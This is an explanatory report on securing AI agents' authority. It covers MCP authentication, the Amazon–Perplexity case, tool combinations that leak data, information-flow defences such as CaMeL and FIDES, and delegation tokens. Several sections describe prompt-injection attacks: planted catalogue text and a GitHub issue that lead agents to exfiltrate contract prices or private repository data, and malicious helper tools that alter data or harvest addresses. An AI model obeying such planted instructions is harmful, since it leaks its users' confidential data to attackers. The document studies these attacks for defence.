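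Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many of the services behind MCP tools did not support OAuth, so users had to give the MCP server an API key. A server can therefore hold a permanent key to the service behind it even if its own login is secure.

In July 2025, the security company Knostic reported finding 1,862 MCP servers running on the public internet, partly by using Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. Knostic checked only 119 of them by hand, so 1,862 is not a count of servers without a login, though people often repeat it as one. All 119 returned their tool lists to anyone who asked, but a server can do that and still require a login before it runs a tool.

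The Vibeish's *518 MCP Servers Scanned*, a later count, reports that 41% of the servers, or about 212, had no authentication. The page is anonymous and deserves little weight, but it makes the useful point that outsiders can learn a good deal about a company's systems from tool names such as `delete_subscription`. The two scans covered different servers and may have defined a missing login differently, so the fall from 100% to 41% isn't evidence of progress. All these counts either predate the July 2026 specification or have no clear date, so they can't show whether it has changed anything.

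### Asana customers and each other's data

A login doesn't protect customers' data if the server then shows it to other customers. Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown one company's data to users of the server at other companies. Asana took the server offline and restored it on 17 June. The bug may have affected about 1,000 customers. Asana said the bug did not result from an attack.

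The people who could have seen the data were customers with valid accounts, so a stricter login would not have kept them out. Checking that a token is genuine and meant for Asana doesn't ensure that the server returns only that customer's records. The server has to take the customer's identity from the verified token and use it in every lookup, including lookups in temporary copies kept for speed. Model Context Protocol now includes similar advice for data that a server stores between calls. A buyer can test this by opening two trial accounts and checking whether an agent logged in to one can retrieve a record from the other.

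### Whose permission counts

OAuth requires agreement from both the user, who approves access on the consent page, and the service, which can refuse to issue a token to a client it doesn't want. An agent that operates a browser can act without the service's agreement, because it uses the website through the session of a user who has already logged in. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US federal court case, is about whether the user's permission is enough in that situation.

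Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to have the assistant send an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

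Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding of strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a customer's permission isn't enough without permission from the company that owns the computers. Konnath's (2026) *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that Amazon defended the injunction on appeal and called the tool "a textbook violation".

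The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. It held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity "accesses" its computers, because the user accesses them with the help of Perplexity's tool. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to rule on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to such agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, and welcomed the result.

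The ruling concerns only a temporary ban, and the dispute is still undecided, so it does not settle whether the user's permission is enough. Retail Insight Network reports that the court confined its decision to the facts before it and set no broader principles for AI agents or for liability under other laws. For example, a website may still be able to enforce its terms of use as a contract. The court also relied on the assistant being unable to operate independently of the user, so an agent that logs in from its maker's servers at night with a stored password would be a harder case.

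If a service could veto every tool its customers use, a shop could shut out any assistant that compares its prices with a competitor's. But a service that can't tell agents from people will find it harder to detect fraud or limit automated traffic. An agent that identifies itself makes those tasks easier but is also easier to block. For the filter purchase, the manufacturer can avoid a dispute over access by using only services whose owners have agreed to deal with its agent.

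### The freight broker's token

The broker has agreed, and its authorisation server issues a token to the purchasing agent. If the broker uses OAuth and puts the details into the token in readable form, they might look like this:

| Field | Value | What the broker's agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | `login.broker.example` | The broker's own authorisation server issued the token |
| Audience | `agent.broker.example` | The token is meant for the freight agent |
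| Client | `https://manufacturer.example/agent.json` | The authorisation server issued it to the manufacturer's purchasing agent |
| Subject | The employee's account | The agent is acting for this employee |
| Scope | `bookings:create` | The holder may book deliveries |
| Expiry | 15:00 today | The broker must refuse the token after that |

The broker's signature protects all of these fields from tampering. It doesn't prove that the purchasing agent is presenting the token, because anyone who steals an ordinary access token can use it until it expires or the broker withdraws it.

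Even when the right agent holds the token, it doesn't contain the purpose of the task or details such as the 200 filters, the delivery address and the €280 price. If the agent is misled by an email into booking ten lorries to a stranger's warehouse for €2,800, the token will be valid for all ten bookings.

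## When permitted tools add up to a forbidden result

The purchasing agent can now reach every tool it needs, and someone has checked each one. It can still do something that nobody at the manufacturer allowed. Suppose other sellers can add product listings to the supplier's catalogue, and one of them has hidden an instruction in a product description. The agent then makes three calls:

1. It searches the catalogue for the filter. The result includes the seller's instruction.
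2. It reads the manufacturer's contract prices, which it has to do anyway to check the order.
3. It emails those prices to an address the seller controls, using the mail tool it has for writing to suppliers.

The manufacturer allows the agent to search the catalogue, read contracts and send email, so all three calls pass. Together, they can send contract prices outside the firm, which nobody approved, and checking each call separately doesn't catch this.

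The same thing can happen without an attacker. If the employee asks the agent to negotiate a better price, the agent may tell the supplier what a competitor charges under a confidential contract. That might help the negotiation, but it breaks the contract.

### 720 combinations from 40 tools

The leak needed one tool that returns text written by outsiders, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. Suppose the manufacturer has 40 tools, of which 10 return outsiders' text, 12 read private data, 6 send data out and the other 12 do none of these. That gives 10 × 12 × 6 = 720 ways to pick one tool of each kind.

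If the manufacturer adds one more sending tool, it gets another 12 × 10 = 120 combinations. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on the new tool would need 20 hours to check the new combinations at the same pace. Examining the tool more closely wouldn't reveal the problem, because nothing is wrong with the tool on its own.

The figure of 720 is probably too low, since some tools have two functions. A web search returns outsiders' text, but it also sends the search words to another company. If all ten tools that return outsiders' text can leak data this way, combining any one of them with a private-data tool is enough, which adds 120 pairs.

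However, the count measures exposure rather than likelihood, because some combinations never occur in one session and a model may ignore the instruction. Two firms with 720 combinations each can therefore face very different risks. The count is more useful for comparing changes to one system. Removing a sending tool eliminates 120 combinations, while removing a private-data tool eliminates 60, so it makes sense to start with the group that has the fewest tools.

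### Secure parts that form an insecure whole

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models, mostly for military systems that handled secret and public data together. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives an example of two systems that are secure separately but leak when connected.

Each system counts the secret messages it sends and receives. At some point it stops and publicly announces whether the count was odd or even. An observer of either system alone can't tell from the announcement whether a user sent any secret messages, because the system can send its own at any time.

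When the two systems are connected, each receives the secret messages the other sends. If they exchange three messages and nothing else happens, both announce "odd". If a user also sends one secret message to the first system, that system counts four and announces "even", while the second still announces "odd". An observer who sees two different answers knows that a user sent something secret. This leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues point out that several small leaks can combine into a large one.

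Daryl McCullough, who co-wrote the report, had proposed a stricter requirement called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input may not change anything that affects what the system later does in public. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) shows that connecting systems that meet this requirement produces a system that also meets it. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proves the same for an older requirement, that secret inputs must not affect public outputs, if there is no feedback between the systems.

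Neither result helps much with agents. Agents involve feedback, since each tool result shapes the next call. Nobody can prove that a language model is restrictive, because any text in its context may affect anything it writes.

### Two safe links that are unsafe together

Gong and Qian's *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* examines which links between separately run systems are safe. It proposes two principles. Under autonomy, any access that a system permits on its own must stay permitted after it joins the others. Under security, any access that it forbids on its own must stay forbidden, including indirect access through another system.

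One of their examples has two systems with three members each. Suppose that at the manufacturer, a director may read a manager's files and the manager may read a clerk's, but nobody may read upwards. The supplier has the same rules. The firms then add two links:

- The manufacturer's clerk may read the files of the supplier's manager.
- The supplier's clerk may read the files of the manufacturer's manager.

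Two links between a manufacturer and a supplier can each be safe alone but together allow access that the manufacturer forbids. One link lets the manufacturer's clerk reach the supplier's manager, and the other lets the supplier's clerk reach the manufacturer's manager. Because the supplier's manager can reach the supplier's clerk, the manufacturer's clerk can use both links to get at their own manager's files.

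A computer can find such violations fairly quickly by working out everything that each member can reach in any number of steps and comparing this with each firm's own rules. Deciding which links to drop is much harder. Gong and Qian proved that finding the largest safe set of links is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A firm can add links one by one and reject any that causes a violation. This is fast and always safe, but an early link may rule out two useful ones later. *Computational issues in secure interoperation* (Gong and Qian, 1996) adds that in a general setting the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve it in every case.

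One of their results looks encouraging for MCP, where one host connects to many servers. If every system connects only to a central one and each connection is safe, the whole arrangement is safe. The same holds for tree-shaped networks, but not for rings. However, the result covers only access that one of the systems already forbids internally. It doesn't cover the manufacturer's rule that contract prices must not reach an outside seller, because that rule involves both the contract tool and the mail tool, and no check of a single connection includes both.

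Agents also break some of the theory's assumptions:

- The access lists are fixed. An agent can find new tools during a task, and the freight broker's agent may pass data to tools that the manufacturer can't see.
- A member either may read a file or may not. The purchasing agent may use a contract price to check an order but not to impress another supplier.
- Every possible path counts as access. In an agent, any tool result can influence any later call, so there is a possible path from every tool that reads to every tool that sends. By this standard, almost every useful agent is insecure.

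The last point suggests that even when the tools are well chosen, something outside the model has to block some of the paths between them.

### A public bug report and private repositories

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such a leak with GitHub's official MCP server. A programmer's agent could access both their public and private repositories, which are project folders. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for the agent.

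When the programmer asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted one. It then collected information from the private repositories, including the programmer's salary and plans to move abroad, and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository.

All three steps were within the agent's permissions, and all three tools came from the same trusted server. Invariant Labs said the server's code had no flaw that GitHub could simply patch. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, one of the strongest models at the time, so a capable model was not enough to prevent the leak. However, we can't tell from one demonstration how often such attacks succeed, and Invariant Labs sold software to detect them. It recommended, among other things, letting an agent use only one repository per session, which would have prevented this leak.

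### How common the ingredients are

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how many real tools could take part in a leak of this kind. They collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools. A language model read the tool definitions and human reviewers checked the results, which left 5,666 candidates. The researchers then tried these in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and confirmed 1,062 of them.

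| What the tool can do | Tools | Servers with such a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Return text that outsiders can write | 487 | 128 |
| Read private data | 406 | 155 |
| Send data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

In total, 8.7% of the tools and 27% of the servers could take part in a chain. The true shares may be higher, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers could not easily get. Only two servers offered all three abilities that a chain needs, so someone who reviews servers one at a time will almost never see a complete chain.

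Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains from popular tools, nine of them by randomly combining tools from different servers. They planted instructions where the first tool would read them and ran each chain ten times, with Cursor set to run tool calls without asking for approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but there were only 36 leaks in the 100 runs.

Some chains leaked far more often than others. One that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email leaked in eight runs out of ten. Another, which combined a web scraper, a work planner and a site for cataloguing record collections, never leaked. Zhao and colleagues think this is because there was little reason for the model to use those three tools together. The variation is another reason not to treat the 720 combinations as equally serious risks.

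Zhao and colleagues also ran the chain that ended in an email with seven model settings, up to five host programs and three wordings of the attack. DeepSeek R1 leaked in 75% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 71%, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never leaked in 75 attempts each. The choice of model matters, but every model was tested with the same three wordings, and a real attacker could keep rewriting the text until it worked on a particular model.

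*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a larger sample. An automated analysis of 15,452 servers, followed by a final review, found 118 vulnerable paths on 87 servers (about 0.6%). *Unsafe by Flow* counted faults in a server's own code, such as a path that lets untrusted input reach a sensitive operation, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted tools that could contribute to a leak even if they worked perfectly. A mail server with flawless code can still send out contract prices, so fixing all 118 faults would leave the composition problem almost unchanged.

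Dhamsania (2026) reports in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time when researchers at Palo Alto Networks connected five servers to one agent. Dhamsania takes the figure from another company's blog and gives no details of the attacks or the model, so the figure is of little use for estimating a firm's own risk.

### Malicious helpers for honest tools

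None of the tools in those chains was malicious. An attacker who gets even one malicious tool into an agent's set can use it to collect data from the others. This form of tool poisoning is subtle because the tool may also do everything listed in its description.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, built several such tools. One helped format input for a YouTube search tool, so agents ran it first, and it could change the search words. Another was described as validating stock data but raised the prices by 10%. A third was described as checking whether users had entered the right location, and it asked for their current address for comparison.

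The researchers then automated the process. For each of 66 real tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex collections, their system wrote malicious helpers and tested them in agents. These 66 were the tools, out of 281, that were easy to set up. Agents called the helpers alongside 50 of the tools, and the helpers collected data from 48 and altered the input or output of 45. The researchers counted a tool if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds, so the counts show that an attack is possible but not how often it works.

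Li, Cui and colleagues tried four existing defences on ten of the tools. Without any defence, the helpers collected data in 46% to 49% of attempts, depending on whether they ran before or after the real tool. With the defences, the range was 40% to 61%, which is no clear improvement. Some defences scanned tool results for instructions, but the helpers returned only ordinary data. Another removed details irrelevant to the task, but a location is clearly relevant to a location checker. The best of the four removed tools that the task didn't need, though it sometimes removed the real tool too.

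Checking tools before connecting them is a better defence against this attack than against the leaks in the previous tests, because there is a malicious tool to find. A reviewer could reject any helper tool that asks for more data than the tool it claims to help.

### Keeping the three kinds of tool apart

The most direct remedy is to give no session all three kinds of tool. The programmer Simon Willison popularised this idea in June 2025, when he called the combination a "lethal trifecta". Meta published a similar rule that October, which says that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside.

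A host can choose the two during a session instead of in advance. Gong and Qian mention an older policy, the Chinese Wall, under which using one permission automatically removes another. The manufacturer's host could start a session with all 40 tools and, once the session has read both a contract and a catalogue page, withdraw the tools that send data.

For the filter purchase, the manufacturer could divide the work like this:

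1. One session searches the catalogue. It returns a part number, a price and a stock level, and nothing else.
2. A second session has access to the contract but not to the catalogue. It checks whether the terms allow the order at that price.
3. Ordinary code puts the part number and quantity into a standard email and sends it to the address in the contract.

The seller's instruction can reach the first session, but that session has no contract prices to steal. The arrangement works only because the sessions exchange values in a fixed format, since a paragraph of notes could carry the instruction into the second session. The seller can still supply a false price, so the second session has to compare it with the contract.

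Separation is easy to explain and does not rely on the model's judgement. Its main drawback is inflexibility. An agent that answers a supplier's questions about a contract has to read the supplier's email, read the contract and send a reply, which takes all three kinds of tool. The manufacturer could have the agent draft the reply and a person send it.

Tools that send data out are also easy to overlook. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, data left not only through email but also through tools that add a page to a shared workspace or create an issue in a project tracker. The freight booking could also leak data if it includes a free-text field for notes to the driver.

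### Labelling data by source and secrecy

A less restrictive remedy is to let one session use all three kinds of tool but track what happens to the data. The host attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for who could have influenced it and one for who may receive it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy piece, and it may go only to people allowed to receive every piece.

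| Data | Who could have influenced it | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Manufacturer | Manufacturer and supplier |
| Product description | Outside sellers | Anyone |
| Contract prices | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Email based on all three | Outside sellers, among others | Manufacturer |

Before the mail tool runs, the host compares the recipient with the label on the email. The seller's address isn't on the list, so the host refuses the call. It does so even if the instruction has fooled the model, because the model can't change the labels.

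A language model mixes everything in its context, so once it has read the product description, the host has to assume that the seller may have influenced everything the model writes afterwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that addresses this problem. It can store an untrusted result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the model needs a fact from the text, a separate model without tools can extract it in a restricted form, such as a number or a yes or no.

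The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that includes office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. They report that it could complete a broad range of tasks while enforcing its rules. Ordinary code enforces the rules, so they hold however clever the attack is. But they hold only for correctly labelled data, and somebody has to give every source its first label.

### Making the plan before reading

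Another approach is to settle the sequence of calls before the model sees any untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built a system called CaMeL on this principle, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For the filter purchase, it would work roughly like this:

1. A first model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: search the catalogue, read the contract, compare the prices, order if they match.
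2. A special interpreter runs the program line by line.
3. When a line needs a fact from the catalogue text, a second model reads the text and returns the fact. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each call, it checks these records against the manufacturer's rules.

An instruction in the catalogue can't add a new step, because the program already exists and contains no line that emails contract prices to anyone. But it can still corrupt a value the program uses. If the program sends the order to "the address in the catalogue", a seller who can edit the listing can change that address, so CaMeL also needs the checks in step 4.

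CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for a system without the protection. That loss is small for a guarantee of this kind, but CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. The guarantee does not stop the second model from returning a false summary, and rules that are too loose will still let harmful calls through. These results are from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher with or without the protection.

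The loss is greater when the agent has to look at something before it can know its next step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has to write out all the branches in advance, such as what to do if a login page appears. This design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. An attacker who controls what appears on the screen can also still steer the agent from one approved branch to another.

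Fixing the plan in advance has few drawbacks for a routine purchase, since the steps are nearly always the same, but it is poorly suited to a request such as "deal with whatever the supplier has written".

### When labels spread

The usual objection to labels is that they spread until the agent can do very little. In the filter purchase, for example, the agent calculates the €4,400 payment from a catalogue price that outsiders can influence. If the manufacturer forbids any payment that outsiders could have influenced, the agent can never buy anything.

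The manufacturer therefore needs exceptions, and a good exception is narrow. For example, code can compare the catalogue price with the contract price of €22 and, if they match, calculate the payment from the contract price. The payment amount then depends only on the manufacturer's own data. Letting an employee override any label by clicking "approve" is a bad exception, because employees who have to do this thirty times a day will soon click without reading.

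Secrecy labels spread in the same way. A summary of a confidential contract is confidential, and so is a report that quotes the summary. After a year, much of the company's archive may carry the strictest label, although most of it contains nothing sensitive. Employees who can't get their work done will copy the text into a new file without a label.

The objection is serious, but it applies to some tasks more than others. CaMeL's results suggest that agents can still complete most of the tasks in AgentDojo when each value carries its own label. A single label for the whole conversation is easier to implement but becomes useless much sooner.

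Labels are weaker still when data passes to another firm, because the manufacturer's host can enforce them only inside its own system. Suppose it sends the delivery address to the freight broker's agent with the label "for this booking only". The broker's software would have to recognise the label, keep it attached while the broker's own model processes the address, and pass it on to the carrier. The manufacturer cannot check any of this, so in practice it is only asking the broker to follow the label and needs a contract to back up that request.

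Labels on incoming data have the opposite problem. The broker could mark any reply as trustworthy, so the manufacturer should ignore the mark and treat the reply as text from outsiders. The most reliable control at the boundary is still to send only the data the booking needs.

### Learning a secret from harmless facts

All these remedies assume that some piece of data is secret. But an agent can also work out a secret from facts that anyone in the firm may see. Suppose a personnel tool gives average salaries by department but never individual ones. In March, a department has ten people with an average salary of €50,000. In April, after one person has left, the average is €49,000. The ten salaries added up to €500,000 and the remaining nine add up to €441,000, so the person who left earned €59,000.

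Labels don't catch this because both averages are open to everyone in the firm, and under the usual rule a combination of two open facts is also open. Separating tools doesn't help either, because the attack needs only one. The attack predates agents, but an agent makes it easier by comparing hundreds of averages in one short program, a task few employees would do by hand.

Other firms can learn about the manufacturer in the same way. The freight broker needs the weight and date of each shipment, but a year of bookings may show it how much the manufacturer produces and when it is short of parts. If the purchasing agent asks a supplier for prices for 200, 2,000 and 20,000 filters, the supplier may guess that the manufacturer is planning to expand.

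To limit this, the host has to track what each recipient has already received across sessions. Differential privacy, a well-developed method for statistics, adds a little random noise to each answer and keeps a running total of how much the answers could reveal together, so the tool can stop answering when the total reaches a limit. This works for averages and counts, but there is no comparable way to add up what a broker learns from fifty delivery notes. A recipient can also get round a limit by using several accounts.

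Repeated actions can also add up. If the €5,000 limit applies to each order, an agent can place ten orders of €4,680 and spend €46,800 without breaking it. A limit on the monthly total would prevent this if orders from all the manufacturer's agents counted towards the same total. According to Surapani and colleagues, the main unresolved gaps in authorising agents are limits on such combined effects and checks at the moment of each call.

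## Passing limited authority along a chain of agents

Suppose the freight broker owns no lorries. Its agent books one from a carrier, which bills the manufacturer's account directly. The broker's agent therefore needs some authority from the manufacturer, in a form the carrier can check.

The quickest way would be for the purchasing agent to hand over its own access token, which lets it spend up to €5,000 on that account. The broker's agent would then be able to spend up to €5,000, although the job costs €280. The carrier couldn't tell that the broker's agent was using the token, and might not learn which employee had started the task. Anyone who stole the token could use it until it expired.

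Shared tokens also make it hard to find out later which agent did what. Deville, in *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, imagines a firm whose 100 employees each start ten agents a day in each of three AI products, or 3,000 agents a day in all. If the agents share their users' credentials, a service such as GitHub records the work of 30 agents under each employee's name. When one of them leaks data, the firm can't tell which one did it, and cancelling the token may stop all 30.

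### The rule for each hop

A grant of authority can be treated as a set of permitted requests. Let $A_0$ be the requests that the original grant permits, and $R_i$ the requests that satisfy the restriction added at hop *i*. After *k* hops, the remaining authority is

$$A_k = A_0 \cap R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_k$$

A request has to pass the original grant and every restriction added since, so no hop can give away more than it received. This narrowing is called attenuation. In the example, the purchasing agent gives the broker's agent authority at 14:00 to book one delivery, for at most €300, within one hour. The broker's agent then passes the job to a sub-agent with limits of its own:

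| Who sets the limits | Operation | Highest price | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Purchases on the manufacturer's account | €5,000 | 18:00 |
| Purchasing agent | One freight booking | €300 | 15:00 |
| Broker's agent | Bookings with one named carrier | €1,000 | 16:00 |
| What the sub-agent may do | One booking with that carrier | €300 | 15:00 |

The broker's agent wrote €1,000 and 16:00, but neither has any effect, because the tighter limits from the previous hop still apply.

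The formula describes a single chain. Attenuation doesn't prevent an agent that receives grants from two sources from combining them, and Deville warns that the agent may use read access from one with write access from the other in a way neither source intended.

### Token exchange

The standard way to trade one OAuth token for another dates from 2020. As Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define it, the exchange could go like this:

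1. The purchasing agent sends the manufacturer's authorisation server a token for the employee, who is the subject of the request, and a token for the broker's agent, which will act. It also names the carrier's service and the scope it wants.
2. The server checks both tokens and its own policy. The employee's token may contain a field, `may_act`, that names who may act for the employee.
3. The server issues a new token for use at the carrier. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.

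The new token can record who is acting for whom:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://carrier.example",
  "sub": "employee@manufacturer.example",
  "scope": "bookings:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "freight-agent@broker.example",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent@manufacturer.example" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field names the current actor, and the one nested inside it names the previous actor. If the request omits the token for the broker's agent, the result is impersonation, meaning the new token identifies only the employee and the carrier can't distinguish the broker's agent from that person.

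The standard doesn't require the new token to grant less access than the old one, so whether access narrows depends on the server's policy. Earlier actors are "informational only", and the standard forbids using them to decide whether to allow a request. The history of actors is the server's account, since the agents don't sign it. Cancelling the old token doesn't automatically cancel the new one, because the exchange doesn't link them.

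A scope such as `bookings:create` also has no place for a limit of €300. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds structured details, such as an amount and a currency. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, advises developers to start describing permissions this way. (He works for Duende, which sells authorisation server software.)

### Capability tokens

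With token exchange, an agent has to contact a server for every new token. The holder of a capability token can add a restriction to it without contacting a server, and nobody who receives the narrowed token can remove that restriction.

Macaroons, a design from 2014, achieve this with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute. The issuer has a secret key *K* and gives the token an identifier *n*. It computes the first fingerprint, and each holder who adds a restriction $r_i$ computes the next:

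$$s_0 = H(K, n), \qquad s_i = H(s_{i-1}, r_i)$$

The token contains *n*, all the restrictions in readable form, and only the latest fingerprint. When the purchasing agent adds "at most €300", it uses $s_0$ as the key to compute $s_1$, and passes on $s_1$ without $s_0$. The broker's agent can add another restriction by computing $s_2$. To remove the €300 limit, it would need $s_0$, which it can't work out from $s_1$. The checker starts from *K*, recomputes the chain, checks that the last fingerprint matches the token's, and tests the request against every restriction.

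This works well inside one firm. It is awkward between firms because anyone who can check a macaroon has *K* and can use it to create tokens that carry no limits. Unless the manufacturer shared *K*, the carrier would have to ask it to check each token.

Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of the token and includes a one-time public key for the next block. Whoever adds a restriction signs it with the matching private key and includes a new public key. The carrier can check the whole chain with the manufacturer's public key, which cannot be used to create tokens.

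Several proposals from 2026 adapt this idea to agents. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes a token that lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. A holder with permission to delegate can derive a token with the same or narrower permissions offline, within limits on the token's lifetime and the length of the chain.

Narrowing a token limits only the copy that the purchasing agent passes on. The agent still has the wider original, and an attacker who takes over the agent can use it.

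### Tying a token to a key

A plain macaroon works for anyone who has it, so a thief could use a stolen one to book a €300 delivery. To prevent this, the issuer can write a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token. The agent then has to prove that it has the matching private key, either by signing a short statement about each request (the DPoP standard) or when it opens the encrypted connection (mutual TLS).

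Key binding doesn't protect against a hijacked agent, because an attacker who controls what the agent does doesn't need to steal its token. It also makes delegation harder, because the purchasing agent can't just forward a key-bound token to the broker's agent, which has a different key. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the first agent uses its own key to sign a further token that is bound to the next agent's key, without contacting a server.

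### What the other firm has to provide

Two firms usually have separate authorisation servers. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general method for this case. It is similar to the method an employer uses to vouch for its employee's agent, except that the manufacturer's authorisation server issues the signed statement through a token exchange. The broker's server checks the statement with the manufacturer's public key and identifies which of its own users the statement refers to. If it can't, it must refuse the request.

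The statement should name only one receiving server, so that the broker can't present it to a third firm. The broker also shouldn't issue a refresh token, which would let the agent keep getting new access tokens after the employee has logged out or lost their rights.

To reach the carrier, the broker repeats the process with its own server. That server may add, remove or change details, so the carrier must trust the broker about what the manufacturer allowed. With a Biscuit, the carrier can check the manufacturer's signature itself.

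| Mechanism | What the carrier needs | What the firms have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange at one server | Willingness to accept the manufacturer's server as a common issuer | Names of services and scopes |
| Identity chaining | The broker's public key and an authorisation server of its own | User names and how limits translate |
| Macaroon | The secret key, or a check by the manufacturer | The meaning of every restriction |
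| Biscuit and similar tokens | The manufacturer's public key | The meaning of every restriction |

Key binding can be added to any of these if the carrier's software can check the proof.

A firm that receives a capability token needs only a public key to check its signatures, but its software must also recognise the token's restrictions to apply them. If a token contains the restriction "pickup before noon" and the carrier's software doesn't recognise it, the software has to refuse the request, because ignoring the restriction would widen the authority.

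### Identity or capability

Deville likens the two approaches to two ways of sharing a Google document. The owner can list the people who may open it, or create a link that works for anyone who has it. The list shows who has access, but someone has to approve each person. A link removes that step, but the owner loses track of who has it.

The main argument for giving each agent its own identity is accountability. A firm can see which agent acted, change that agent's permissions in one place, and use the login systems it already has. But asking a person to approve every new agent brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them, and a token issued to an agent that exists for 15 minutes may stay valid for much longer.

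Capabilities suit short-lived agents better, because the agent that hands over the work can create the token itself. They also address the confused deputy problem, as Hardy argued. Their weakness is that nobody can foresee every permission a task will need. In one of Deville's examples, an agent rents a car to match a flight, and then the flight becomes unavailable, so the agent needs to cancel the rental. Nobody could have granted permission to cancel that rental before it existed, and permission to cancel any booking would be too broad.

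Deville proposes that the rental service issue a capability when it accepts the booking. Only the agent that made the booking could use it to cancel, and only until pickup, so the agent also needs an identity. Deville writes for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that promotes such credentials, and goes too far in claiming that OAuth has no concept of delegation chains. Token exchange has recorded them since 2020, though only weakly. Still, the conclusion that agents need both capabilities and identities seems right. In the filter purchase, a capability can stop a €2,800 booking, and the manufacturer can use an identity to find out whom to call when the lorry doesn't arrive.

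### One delivery, €300, one hour

Suppose the broker's agent now has a key-bound token with the limits above, and the carrier receives these requests:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| 14:20, one lorry for €280 | Allowed |
| 14:25, a second lorry for €280 | Refused only if someone has recorded the first booking |
| 14:30, ten lorries for €2,800 | Refused because the price is over €300 |
| 14:40, one lorry for €280, from a thief with a copy of the token | Refused because the thief doesn't have the key |
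| 15:05, one lorry for €280 | Refused because the token has expired |
| 14:20, one lorry for €280, to a stranger's warehouse | Allowed, unless the token fixes the address |

The second row shows that a token can't hold a record of how often it has been used, so the carrier has to store the token's identifier after the first booking and check for it before accepting another. This check fails if the broker's agent takes the token to two carriers, because neither knows about the booking with the other.

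The last row shows misuse within the limits. The manufacturer can prevent it by adding the delivery address to the token, and could also fix the pickup point and the load. But the purchasing agent must know each fixed detail in advance, and the broker's agent can't change it if, say, the loading dock is closed.

### Five sub-agents with €300 each

Price limits have the same weakness as the limit of one delivery. Suppose the broker's agent asks five sub-agents to find a lorry and gives each a token with a €300 limit. Each token is valid under the rule because it allows no more than the token it came from. But together the five sub-agents can spend €1,500, and the employee's budget has only €600 left after the filters.

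Splitting the €300 equally would prevent overspending, but no carrier will send a lorry for €60, so someone has to keep a shared total instead. For example, each carrier could ask the manufacturer's payment tool to reserve the price before it confirms a booking. If the first booking reserves €280, only €20 is left, and the tool refuses the other four. If that booking falls through, the tool releases the money. The tool has to handle requests one at a time, because otherwise it could approve two bookings against the same €300.

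With a shared total, no carrier can confirm a booking while the manufacturer's system is down, so capability tokens lose the advantage of working offline. In this example, it is easier to give the five sub-agents permission only to request quotes, while the broker's agent keeps the right to book. But that works only if a single agent does all the spending.

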